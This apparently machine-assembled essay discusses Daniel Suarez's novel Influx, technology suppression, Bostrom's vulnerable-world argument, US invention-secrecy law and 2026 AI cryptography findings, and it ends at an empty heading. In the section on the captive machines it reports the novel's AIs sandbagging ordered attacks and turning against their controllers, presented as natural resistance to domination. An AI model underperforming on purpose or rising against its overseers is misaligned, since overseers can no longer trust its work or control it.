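# Daniel Suarez's novel Influx and the secret suppression of technology

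## The novel and how its secret bureau works

*Influx* is a techno-thriller by the American novelist Daniel Suarez about a covert US agency, the Bureau of Technology Control. The bureau seizes inventions it considers too disruptive, hides them from the public and keeps using them itself. It holds inventors who refuse to work for it in a secret prison. Dutton published the book on 20 February 2014, and its German title is *Control*. In 2015 it won the Prometheus Award for best novel, which the Libertarian Futurist Society gives to fiction that champions individual rights or shows the abuse of state power. The other finalists included Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* and Terry Pratchett's *Raising Steam* (Libertarian Futurist Society, *2015 Prometheus Best Novel Winners Announced*, 2015).

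Before turning to fiction, Suarez earned a degree in English literature and spent nearly two decades designing software, partly as a systems analyst for Fortune 1000 companies, according to *About the Author* on his website. His first novel, *Daemon*, is about a computer program that carries out its creator's instructions after his death. Literary agents found it "too technical", he said in *Carsten Kuhr Interviews Daniel Suarez* (2015), so he published it himself in 2006 and aimed it at IT workers and game developers. Dutton reissued it in 2009, and it became a bestseller. The sequel, *Freedom™*, followed in 2010, and *Kill Decision*, about autonomous drones, in 2012. *Influx* was his fourth book.

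### The premise and the plot

The novel starts from the familiar complaint that people in the 1960s expected fusion power, cures for cancer and thinking machines, but got only better phones. In the book, these inventions exist, but a secret bureau keeps them from the public. According to Liptak's *Daniel Suarez's Influx Shows The Paranoid Side of Techno-Optimism*, the US government set up the bureau in the middle of the Cold War to collect major advances and stop them from disrupting the world. It locked away fusion, cancer cures, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. Kirkus Reviews' *Influx* adds artificial intelligence and quantum computing to the list, and notes that the bureau also uses the technologies it quarantines. Its staff therefore live decades ahead of everyone else.

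The agency appears in no federal budget or organisation chart, according to Fourmilab's 2018 review, *Influx*, and its officials decide when society is ready for a given technology. Its director, Graham Hedrick, presents this as protecting social order. Suarez does not believe such an agency exists. He described the missing-future idea to Kuhr as a tongue-in-cheek indictment of what now passes for innovation, meaning software that inserts itself into an existing industry and cashes out.

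The hero, Jon Grady, is a physicist who flunked out of a state college and has an online master's degree. His partner, Bertrand Alcot, is a retired Columbia professor who spent years trying to disprove Grady's theories and failed. They build a machine that reflects gravity. On the night it works, an anti-technology sect called the Winnowers storms the laboratory, ties everyone to the apparatus and sets off a bomb.

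Grady wakes up unharmed in a futuristic office. Hedrick tells him he is now a guest of the bureau and invites him to continue his research there in secret. Grossberg explains in *Innovation, new technology, transparency, secrecy, government control and the totalitarian temptation* that Grady refuses because he thinks it wrong to keep scientific knowledge from the public. The bureau takes his technology anyway and sends him to Hibernity, its prison for inventors who say no.

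Hibernity is a place of isolation, interrogation and torture. Liptak reports that other prisoners have slowly taken it over without their captors noticing. One of them, the nuclear physicist Archibald Chattopadhyay, guides Grady. The prisoners call themselves the Resistors. The bureau's monitoring AI, Varuna, eventually comes to sympathise with them.

After years in prison, Grady escapes and goes to the federal agents who are hunting the Winnowers for mass murder, according to Bookreporter. He first has to prove his identity to them, because he is officially dead. Meanwhile, Hedrick devotes the bureau's resources to recapturing him. Hedrick's security chief, Morrison, is a former special-forces soldier who commands a staff of his own squabbling clones. The bureau also created Alexa, whose altered DNA gives her long life, high intelligence and a perfect body. The book ends in a large battle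 with power suits, genetically enhanced soldiers and, according to GeekDad's *The Latest Sci-Fi Novel From Daniel Suarez* (2014), lots of explosions.

### The first containment, step by step

The first two chapters follow the seizure of Grady's laboratory from start to finish. The bureau takes both the invention and its inventors and hides that they still exist, an operation it calls containment. AbeBooks' *Influx* page carries both chapters from an advance uncorrected proof, so some wording may differ in the finished book.

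The bureau's involvement begins with funding. Grady raised his capital by promising work on chiral superconductors, which he had no plans to pursue, because investors would pay for it. The two fund managers who visit him, Albert Marrano and Sloan Johnson, cannot follow the science, but they know that the government has put money into the company. Grady correctly supposes that someone in government liked his mathematics. The bureau's books list his laboratory as "incubator sixty-three", which suggests that there are dozens of others.

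Sameer Kulkarni, the bureau's man on the scene, reflects on the reasoning behind these investments as he walks through the shabby offices. He thinks breakthroughs seldom come from the expected people. In his view, graduates of the best schools got in by mastering conformity, and Silicon Valley investors all chase the same idea until the bubble bursts. So the bureau backs eccentric B and C students, mostly far from the technology hubs, and leaves them alone so that nobody influences them, though most of them fail.

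Investing this way lets the bureau detect discoveries early. It already owns a stake in the company and watches the building, so it doesn't have to search the world's laboratories for a gravity mirror. The policy is odd for an agency whose stated purpose is to prevent upheaval, because it helps produce the discoveries that the bureau then confiscates. Grady was using thirty thousand dollars of electricity an hour, and he might never have finished the machine without backers. The bureau's terms "incubators" and "harvester teams" suit this practice better than they suit a regulator's work.

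The bureau next needs someone to watch the device run, because Varuna has simulated Grady's designs and the results were inconclusive. Kulkarni arrives as an outside expert, a Princeton plasma physicist under contract to the fund to tell the investors whether the claims are real. The disguise works well because most of it seems to be true. He has the credentials, and he once wrote a paper with Alcot, who greets him as an old friend.

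The machine suspends a coil of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in liquid helium about two degrees above absolute zero. Grady's team supplies it with fifty megawatts. Grady pours beer into the field, and it falls upward. Kulkarni suspects magnetism, since a strong enough magnetic field can levitate water, and asks whether the effect survives in a vacuum. Alcot says it does, and that it also works on nonmagnetic materials. Kulkarni eventually throws golf balls through the field, shouting with joy as their paths bend.

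During the demonstration, it also emerges that Grady has filed no patent application, so no patent office holds a description of his discovery. He does not want to patent the discovery itself because he regards it as a basic fact about the universe that everyone should share. Marrano complains that the machine uses enough power for a hundred thousand homes to float a mouthful of malt liquor, and Grady concedes that commercial use would require unlimited, cheap, portable energy. That requirement makes the mirror nearly worthless to an investor, but not to the bureau, which has fusion and is about to take the mirror.

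Kulkarni leaves the room, saying he will call the fund's technical advisers. Alone in a conference room, he speaks to Varuna, whose voice he hears inside his head. Varuna tells him that if the designs work, the result will be a "tier-one branch event". The chapters do not define the phrase, but it evidently refers to the highest level of disruption, a point at which history could fork. Kulkarni submits his images and measurements, and Varuna confirms the rating.

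He asks what has leaked over the past seventy-two hours. Varuna reports 47 intercepted emails, 8 intercepted voice messages and 14 attempted posts to social media. The bureau stopped some of these and diverted the rest to the Decoy Net, which sent back simulated replies from the people Grady's team had tried to reach. The friendly replies convinced the researchers that the news was out, so they had no reason to try another route. Blocked messages would have made them suspicious, and they might have driven to a newspaper. The bureau had contained every message before Kulkarni approved anything.

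Kulkarni concludes that the decision is still his only after hearing that nothing has escaped. Varuna recommends containment almost instantly, he agrees, and it logs the time. A human being has formally authorised the seizure, but the harvester team was standing by before he asked for it, Varuna had supplied most of the facts as well as the recommendation, and nobody outside the bureau had any say. Kulkarni feels real regret and tells himself that the seizure is necessary.

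About two dozen men carry out the raid in gas masks and power-company jumpsuits, a plausible disguise at a building that uses so much electricity. They bring down Grady and the fund managers, Marrano and Johnson, with Tasers and tie the whole group to the gravity machine. Marrano and Johnson have invented nothing, but the raiders remove them too because they have seen the beer fall upward.

Their leader calls himself Richard Louis Cotton, the Lord's Winnower. He performs for a video camera, denouncing Grady's research as an offence against God. The camera is bulky and old, and an antenna rig seems to be sending the pictures elsewhere. When Grady warns him about the security cameras, Cotton says he wants his face seen. He then lights a fuse, preaches a last sermon into the video camera and walks out.

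Reviewers differ on what the Winnowers are. Kirkus Reviews takes Cotton more or less at his word, as a self-appointed prophet who wants to halt technological progress, while Fourmilab lists the use of Luddite terrorists among the bureau's own methods. The opening chapters support Fourmilab's reading. The raiders appear as soon as Kulkarni gives his order, and a voice on their radio announces "Harvester Nine inbound". They know how to shut down a bank of high-energy capacitors, which Grady finds strange for people who hate machines. Cotton also gives his victims a small, almost apologetic shrug at the door.

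Blaming a sect for the bombing helps the bureau conceal its role. The bombing explains the wrecked laboratory and the missing scientists, and the sect gives the police someone to chase. The sect's supposed motive has nothing to do with whether the machine worked, so investigators have little reason to ask what Grady had found. But a sect that has publicly murdered scientists also attracts a federal manhunt. Much later in the plot, when Grady gets out, he turns to the agents running that manhunt.

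### Rivals inside the bureau

The bureau is already losing its monopoly when Grady arrives. Kirkus Reviews mentions breakaway elements in Russia and Asia, and a new US director of intelligence who has begun to look into Hedrick's agency. Liptak places the rival factions in Russia and China and says that some of the bureau's AI programs have broken away to help them. In his reading, these rivals seem to be the main reason for Grady's imprisonment. That gives Hedrick a motive he would prefer to hide, because a new technology is an advantage in a private arms race with competitors who already have much of what the bureau has. The factions also weaken his official case that secrecy keeps dangerous inventions under the control of one responsible group, since the bureau lost control of them to its own people.

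### Reception and film rights

Most reviewers liked the book, and many compared Suarez to Michael Crichton. Publishers Weekly's *Influx* (2013) called him a worthy successor. *Daniel Suarez's Influx Is Super Fluxing Bitchin'!*, a post on Scientific American's former blog network, put him above Crichton for facing scientific difficulties that Crichton sometimes glossed over. Booklist called the book a "magnificent tour de force," as quoted in The Big Thrill's *Influx by Daniel Suarez*.

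The complaints are mostly about craft. Kirkus Reviews found the characters stock types, noticed a plot hole and a loose thread, and thought the final battle belonged on an IMAX screen. Liptak expected to be annoyed but enjoyed what he called a pulpy, unrestrained story, with one objection to the bureau's logic. He understood its stated purpose as preventing overpopulation, and pointed out that people tend to have fewer children as education and living standards rise, so hoarding the means to a better life would work against that goal.

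20th Century Fox optioned the novel for film before publication, as Gizmodo's *Fox grabs scifi thriller Influx for a movie adaptation* reported, but by April 2020 the project had come to nothing, according to Reactor. Sony Pictures acquired the book that month and chose David S.F. Wilson to direct, according to Deadline's *Sony Acquires Sci-Fi Thriller Novel Influx* (2020). Shanfeld's *Will Smith to Star in Sci-Fi Thriller 'Resistor' From Sony Pictures* (2024) reported that Smith would star in the film, now titled *Resistor*, and that the producers were looking for a director. They were still looking in 2025, when Suarez told his readers that Sony had a finished script, according to the Libertarian Futurist Society's *Author's update*. PhillyVoice's *Will Smith to play FBI agent investigating a prison murder* (2026) reported on 14 May 2026 that Smith had not appeared in a film since *Bad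 Boys: Ride or Die*, so *Resistor* had not reached cinemas by then.

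## What the novel argues about suppression and about captive AI

### The case for the bureau

The bureau argues that some inventions would change society faster than people could adapt. Cheap fusion would wreck the finances of every country that depends on selling oil. A treatment that stopped ageing would upset pensions, inheritance and the size of the population. People might adjust to either change over two generations, but hardly in five years, so the bureau believes someone should examine each invention first and release it when the world can cope. Suarez wants readers to find this argument persuasive. He told GeekDad that he deliberately makes his antagonists convincing because very few people set out to be villains.

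The bureau's official brief, quoted in Publishers Weekly's review, is to assess an invention's "social, political, environmental and economic impacts with the goal of preserving social order". According to Fourmilab, the bureau also promises to release inventions once human nature and institutions are "ready". Liptak reports the stated purpose as preventing overpopulation, but thinks the real one is absolute control, ultimately over the whole United States. The two stated purposes overlap a little, since cures and longer lives might increase the population. But the goal of preserving social order could justify hiding almost any invention, including a gravity mirror, which fear of overpopulation gives no reason to hide.

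In a passage from Goodreads' *Influx Quotes*, someone reminds Grady that nuclear power, the transistor and the laser all existed by the 1960s, then asks, "Do you really think the pinnacle of innovation since that time is Facebook?" The speaker is presumably Hedrick, since Bookreporter describes him making the same point when he and Grady meet. It is a good recruiting line, but his own agency maintains the stagnation he is mocking.

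Suarez accepts part of the premise. When Publishers Weekly asked him whether technology is outrunning people's ability to adapt, he said "Absolutely" and explained that no single person can understand how modern systems interact. He found encouragement in the example of the Kodak Brownie, a portable camera that newspaper columnists in 1900 expected to destroy privacy. He said society is always a step behind, but people keep weaving a new social fabric as the old one unravels.

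Suarez's remarks to GeekDad about fusion also weaken the argument from speed. He had seen projections in which the world would have to build a billion-dollar reactor every month for decades to replace its present energy sources. Even a sudden invention can take a generation to have its effects, which leaves time for ordinary politics. This reply works for power stations but not for a weapon that any student could assemble from household parts.

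### Bostrom's black ball

That weapon is the central example in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the serious philosophical argument closest to the bureau's. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

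Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that are highly illegal, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

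Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would want to keep this secret, but he could persuade colleagues to stop publishing only by telling them why, which would spread the idea. If the government then banned nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, it could not explain the ban. Physicists who had lost their jobs would speculate about the reason, and some would guess right. Someone would publish, spies would carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists would discover it for themselves. Bostrom concludes that censorship is "at best a stopgap measure".

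The bureau partly solves this by removing the physicists along with the physics, but it has no good answer to rediscovery. In the chapters that AbeBooks carries, Alcot, tied to the gravity machine and expecting to die, says that someone else will someday make the same discovery. Kulkarni thinks Grady's idea is a rare "virgin birth" that nobody had conceived before. Whether the bureau's policy can work depends on which of them is right. Seizing one man achieves very little if three other laboratories are close behind him, though it achieves a lot if nobody else would have had his idea for a century. Different people often make the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, so a story about a lone genius makes suppression look more workable than it usually would be.

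Bostrom rejects a general halt to technological development as unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers to slow dangerous lines of work and speed up protective ones. He argues, for instance, that nobody should work on using lasers to enrich uranium, because a cheaper route to bomb material would do more harm than slightly cheaper nuclear power would do good. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous biology. A few closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis as a service, rather than everyone being able to own a machine.

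These measures cover only some possible black balls. For general protection, Bostrom thinks the world would need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a collar with cameras and microphones while AI monitors the feeds for signs of an attack. At about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He acknowledges that such a system could protect despots, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might permanently block political progress. One safeguard would be to require several independent parties to consent before anyone could use the system. He presents the hypothesis as one reason to build these powers but doesn't say whether, all things considered, anyone should.

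The bureau falls well outside this argument. A cure for cancer does not threaten to kill 15% of humanity, and people die every year that it is hidden. If the bureau were worried about black balls, it would release its medicines and protective inventions first, and would have little reason to build an arsenal for its own use.

Bostrom's proposals are in some ways harsher than the bureau's conduct. The Panopticon would monitor everybody, whereas the first containment depends on close surveillance of one laboratory. Bostrom also allows that a global authority might keep nuclear weapons in case someone cheats. Under his hypothesis alone, a single dominant superpower could impose the necessary controls on everyone else.

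The novel raises a similar worry in a passage that Chris Hardie quotes. A character believes that humans can now destroy their entire ecosystem, and that only a "civic gene" that made people act for later generations could save the species. Bostrom also considers changing people's motives but expects little from it. If one person can destroy a city, he thinks that halving the number of people who want to might lower this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%.

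### Suarez's answer

When GeekDad asked Suarez which technology would best justify the bureau, he replied that "there is no good argument for the BTC's existence". He said it would decay into a tyranny over time, however noble its goals. He argued that if human nature "still remains in the dark ages", as Hedrick admits, the same is true of Hedrick and his staff. Suarez would rather live in a free, error-prone and quarrelsome society where people constantly challenge ideas and authority.

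Suarez accepts regulation but wants it to happen in public. When Publishers Weekly asked whether a benign version of the bureau could have a role, he said no, but added that society is right to require driving licences and restrict access to radioactive isotopes. He opposes unaccountable power, whether it belongs to a government, a church, a corporation or "the local bowling league". But he told GeekDad that a democracy has to keep enough power to act effectively while spreading it as widely as it can, and that this balance needs constant debate.

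Suarez told both interviewers that the bureau represents his reaction to growing secrecy and the imbalance of power it creates. He said "recent revelations" had shown how little the public knew about the use of technology to wield power. He did not name them, but Edward Snowden had exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency months before the book came out.

These objections apply to the bureau's secrecy, its freedom from any outside check and its private use of the technology it takes. Without these features and its prison, the bureau would look much like a licensing agency, which Suarez would accept. The novel therefore argues against secret suppression by a body that keeps the benefits for itself. It doesn't refute the idea that some technologies should stay out of general use, and Suarez's example of the isotopes suggests that he never meant it to.

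Suarez's prediction of tyranny is harder to assess, because a novelist can make any agency become tyrannical. But the plot suggests a mechanism. The bureau uses the technology it confiscates, which puts it decades ahead of the police, the army and the rest of the government, so nobody is strong enough to correct it. A regulator that locked confiscated machines away would at least stay weaker than the state that created it.

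Bostrom's example remains a problem for Suarez's demand for openness. A legislature can debate isotope controls in public because knowing that uranium is dangerous doesn't give anyone uranium. If the danger is a simple idea, explaining the rule may reveal it. But Bostrom also notes that a government that justifies drastic measures with secret information risks becoming dangerously unaccountable. A partial solution is to publish the rule, the name of the authority and the right of appeal while withholding the technical details. Suarez doesn't discuss this in either interview.

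Some readers wanted Suarez to treat the case for suppression more fairly. Kemper, who reviewed the novel on Goodreads in 2016, found it strange that Grady never wonders what a fusion reactor would do to the world economy or who might turn the bureau's secrets into weapons. Kemper thought Suarez skipped a real ethical argument about the limits of sharing science so that he could have an uncompromising hero and a villain who is completely wrong. Another Goodreads reader, Mike, thought Suarez had accidentally made the bureau's case. The antimatter guns and gravity weapons in the last battle convinced him that keeping such things from the public was a service to the world, even though the people doing it had become cartoonishly evil.

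The Winnowers could have supplied the missing argument. Plenty of people sincerely and publicly oppose particular technologies on religious, environmental or safety grounds. Cotton speaks as one of them, but he preaches that advanced technology holds no answers, then lights a fuse. If he is also the bureau's employee, as the opening chapters suggest, he doesn't mean what he preaches, and Suarez never has to answer it. Using the Winnowers as a front works well as a plot device, but it means that everyone who restricts technology in the story is a liar. Alcot asks Cotton what he is doing, if not playing God, when he decides who lives and who dies, a question better put to Hedrick.

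### The libertarian reading

Grossberg, writing for the Libertarian Futurist Society, sees the danger of government control over information as the novel's central theme. He describes a bureau that monopolises inventions to preserve the power of an elite, and concludes more generally that prohibitions, political controls and unaccountable elites have historically tended to make bad situations much worse. Suarez would agree about the elites, but his suspicion isn't limited to the state, and Grossberg's conclusion is broad enough to include ordinary controls such as driving licences.

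His remarks about genetics make the difference clearer. When GeekDad asked whether he would have his own DNA improved, he first asked, "Who owns those advances?" He feared that companies could patent designed genes and so own the people born with them. He proposed a new bill of rights declaring that all life owns itself and that nobody can patent a genetic sequence. He thought research would continue without monopoly profits. He has also called for a treaty against autonomous weapons.

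Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, goes further than Grossberg. In a blurb on Suarez's website, he describes the novel's idea as "there is nothing so evil as well-meaning people trying to stop technology". Suarez does think that good intentions can lead to hell. But Kelly's line describes the bureau poorly, because the bureau finances inventors, improves on their work and uses the resulting technology. In the book, only the Winnowers claim to want technology stopped.

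### The captive machines

The bureau treats its AIs much as it treats its inventors. According to Liptak, it runs vast networks of programs and discards the simple ones when they make mistakes or have served their purpose. Cleverer ones work as assistants, as Varuna does for Kulkarni. According to the Booklist review that Desertcart reproduces, an AI interrogator in Hibernity tortures Grady to force him to cooperate, so the bureau is using one captive against another.

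According to Bookreporter, Grady tells the federal agents after his escape that the bureau is using its prisoners to try to create consciousness without free will. The bureau is doing this because it wants minds that can have original ideas, but people with original ideas keep refusing to work for it. It would no longer need the prison if it could create an inventive mind that was unable to refuse.

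Varuna's change of heart implies that the project cannot succeed. Suarez explained to GeekDad that Varuna comes to see itself as a consciousness much like a human one, and concludes that all consciousness is essentially equal. Once it understands what the imprisoned Resistors are struggling for, it realises that it wants the same thing. In Varuna's words, "It is in the nature of consciousness to resist domination." Varuna can reason this way without any affection for humans, because it recognises that the bureau commands both it and the Resistors and lets neither leave. The argument depends on the assumption that a conscious machine would mind being commanded, which Suarez asserts more than he shows. Animals evolved reasons to resist capture, but a designer might build a mind without them.

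Sympathy does not free the machines at once. Publishers Weekly's audiobook review quotes their refrain: "I am sorry, but I am going to have to try to kill you." In another line, collected on Goodreads, an AI that is probably Varuna tells Alexa, the bureau's genetically engineered agent, that it will try to kill her "as unsuccessfully as I can". The joke works because the bureau can order an AI to try but can't easily tell a sincere attempt from a feeble one. AI safety researchers call this kind of deliberate underperformance sandbagging. The machines eventually join the uprising openly.

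The bureau has AIs but still needs people. Kulkarni reflects that Grady's insight had never occurred to the other great minds of the age, "biological or synthetic". Suarez told GeekDad that in the novel, evolution has made the human brain more complex than the bureau's AI, though he did not rule out machines that match or exceed the brain. One of the AIs admires the brain as a general-purpose computer that weighs about three pounds and runs on 420 calories a day.

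By late 2026, the idea that machines cannot make great discoveries looked wrong, at least for mathematics. AI proved famous open conjectures that year, including the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

Unlike a proof, though, Grady's discovery required an experiment. Varuna could not determine by simulation whether the gravity mirror would work, so someone had to build it and switch it on.

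If AIs do become the main source of discoveries, those discoveries will be harder to contain. A secret agency can kidnap a physicist, but companies with similar models may reach the same result at nearly the same time. A modern Hedrick would have to control the computers, because locking up Grady would gain him very little.

### Five tests for a restriction

Suarez's objections and the bureau's treatment of Grady raise five questions about how any restriction on technology is run. Bostrom's argument bears more directly on whether a technology is dangerous enough to need restricting.

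1. Is the rule public? Suarez accepts licences and isotope controls because citizens can read the rules and argue about them. A rule can pass this test even if some technical details stay secret.

2. Who can overrule the restrictor? Suarez's worst case is power that answers to no authority but itself. Before Kulkarni orders the containment of Grady's laboratory, he consults only Varuna, which belongs to the bureau.

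3. Does the restrictor keep using the technology? This comes from Suarez's worry about imbalances of power and from his question about who owns an advance. A yes is a warning sign, though it doesn't settle the matter, since Bostrom's global authority might keep a few weapons to deter cheats.

4. What happens to inventors? Grady can work for the bureau in secret or go to Hibernity. An inventor who fails to get a licence can go home, complain to a newspaper and work on something else.

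5. What ends it? Suarez expects even a well-meant bureau to decay, so a restriction needs an expiry date, a regular review or a condition that outsiders can check. Hedrick's agency offers only its own opinion that humanity is not ready yet, and it takes an uprising to remove him.

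## Government secrecy over inventions, cryptography and AI

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application, even if it did not pay for the work and does not own the invention. Thousands of these secrecy orders are in force.

### Secrecy orders on patents

When the patent commissioner finds an application whose publication might harm national security, the US Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* requires the commissioner to let the defence agencies read it. Every reader signs a dated form that stays in the file. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the commissioner must order the invention kept secret. If the government already has a property interest in the invention, the agency can ask for a secrecy order directly.

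The order blocks the patent and the publication of the application. An inventor who knowingly discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both, and may forfeit the application. Anyone who makes an invention in the US also needs a licence to file abroad during the first six months after the US filing, and if the invention is under a secrecy order, the agency behind the order has to agree to the licence.

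The US Patent and Trademark Office issues three types of secrecy orders, some stricter than others, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025). The least strict aims only to prevent illegal exports and allows the inventor to file in certain countries. Another puts the application under the same rules as any other classified document. A general order covers all other cases.

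An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it each year by declaring that the national interest still requires it. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, or petition the patent office to loosen or lift the order. The patent office forwards these petitions to the relevant defence agency, so the side that wanted secrecy makes the decision. As of 2025, the office expected about five petitions a year to lift an order and twenty to modify one or permit disclosure.

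Inventors can claim compensation for the damage that secrecy causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the two sides can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

The patent office counted 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and the Navy and Air Force requested most of them. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025.

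Few of these orders are imposed on people like Grady. The patent office uses the term "John Doe" for orders on private inventors when the government has no stake in their work. It recorded 25 in fiscal 2023 and none in 2024. Most of the other orders presumably concern defence contractors, who expected secrecy when they accepted the funding. That may also explain why so few people petition.

Still, the law has some of the bureau's weaknesses. Anyone can read the rule, but the Federation of American Scientists noted in 2017 that public documents do not describe the programme's full scope. Apart from criminal cases, the statute gives courts a role only in disputes over money. The government may also use an invention it keeps secret, although it then owes the inventor compensation.

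The yearly expiry date does little in practice. The government lifted 40 orders in fiscal 2024, less than 1% of those in force at the start of the year. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the patent office, when asked, had no record of a patent being granted for any of the inventions released in 2018. Perhaps nobody kept track, but a patent that arrives decades late may also not be worth pursuing.

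None of this would have affected Grady. A secrecy order can apply only to inventors who have already described their work to the government, and he never filed a patent application.

### Nuclear information that is secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further by creating a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of the material for them and the use of that material to make energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thought of it, unless the government has declassified it. In principle, a physicist working alone at home could write a page that she has no right to show anyone.

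The government tested this rule in court in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland, an activist who had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb. Morland had no security clearance and said he had used only public sources and interviews. The Department of Energy sued to stop publication, arguing that the article was Restricted Data regardless of how he had obtained the information. In March Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary injunction, a step American courts almost never take against the press.

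The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher who had put together much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine printed the article that November. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

This is roughly what Alcot predicts when he says that someone else will rediscover the gravity mirror. Hansen and Morland were both amateurs, and no agency could have contained everyone with access to a library and enough patience. But the leak didn't lead to private hydrogen bombs, because building one takes plutonium or enriched uranium and a large industrial effort. Governments can guard materials and factories much better than they can guard knowledge of how the bomb works.

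The Atomic Energy Act is a public law, and the magazine's editors could argue their case before a judge who did not work for the Department of Energy. They also stayed out of prison. The government went on building the bombs. The Act is worse than the patent law in one respect, because Restricted Data has no expiry date and stays secret until officials decide to release it.

The government can also classify private inventions. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of SILEX, an Australian company's method of enriching uranium with lasers. Bostrom thinks nobody should pursue this line of work, so some people who reject the bureau's reasoning about cancer cures might accept the government's reasoning about SILEX.

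### Davida's cipher

Cryptography, the mathematics of codes and ciphers, is a harder case because banks, hospitals and ordinary phones depend on it. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a cipher device he had tried to patent. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had requested the order.

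Davida's university protested in public, and the government withdrew the order within about two months, more because of the embarrassment than the formal appeal. Davida could not publish his device, but his university could tell reporters that the order existed. In *Influx*, the bureau denies Grady this remedy by faking his death.

The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group that included mathematicians and an NSA representative recommended that researchers voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The agency now makes little use of patent secrecy, at least by the official count. It sponsored 2 of the 356 new secrecy orders in fiscal 2024 and none in the previous four years.

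### The cryptography pause of 2026

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic was still publishing this kind of work openly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

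VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work from the companies, which are responsible for their own security.

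VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied, but *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that all three had paused at the NSA's request. They said Google's work had almost stopped in November, and one said Anthropic had been holding off since October.

On 2 December the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but wanted industry to upgrade quickly.

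OpenAI and Anthropic followed on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

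The statement announced no pause. The companies described their testing in the present tense, as something that gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That reads like a polite objection to the NSA's request. Reuters' sources could still be right, since a company can pause the search for new attacks while continuing to check what each new model can do.

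Goldwasser (2026), who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, had made her case the day before in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose a weakness, but she objects to slowing the discoveries themselves. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so a ban on trying would leave everyone relying on ciphers that nobody had properly tested. She also doubts that a few laboratories, or one country, can keep mathematics secret. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

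I find her argument strongest where a replacement is ready.

The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the newest encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both planned to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027. Until everyone else has done the same, each new attack is also useful to thieves. That is a reasonable argument for a short pause that ends when the important systems have moved, but a poor one for an indefinite pause.

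Besides a pause, the NSA was considering other proposals, according to Geo News, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography, limits on what commercial users can do, and a first look for the agency at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work once the government classified it.

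Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. One of the anonymous sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called encryption a special case and said the government was right to decide who sees what, and when.

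This case looks more like the bureau than any other real one. The public learned of the request from leaks, and no court or legislature is known to have reviewed it. The agency asking others to stop also breaks codes, so seeing new attacks first would let it use them as well as guard against them. But the researchers remain free, if frustrated, and the government told the public to replace the weak encryption, whereas Hedrick would have kept the weakness secret.

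### Andreessen's claim about classified mathematics

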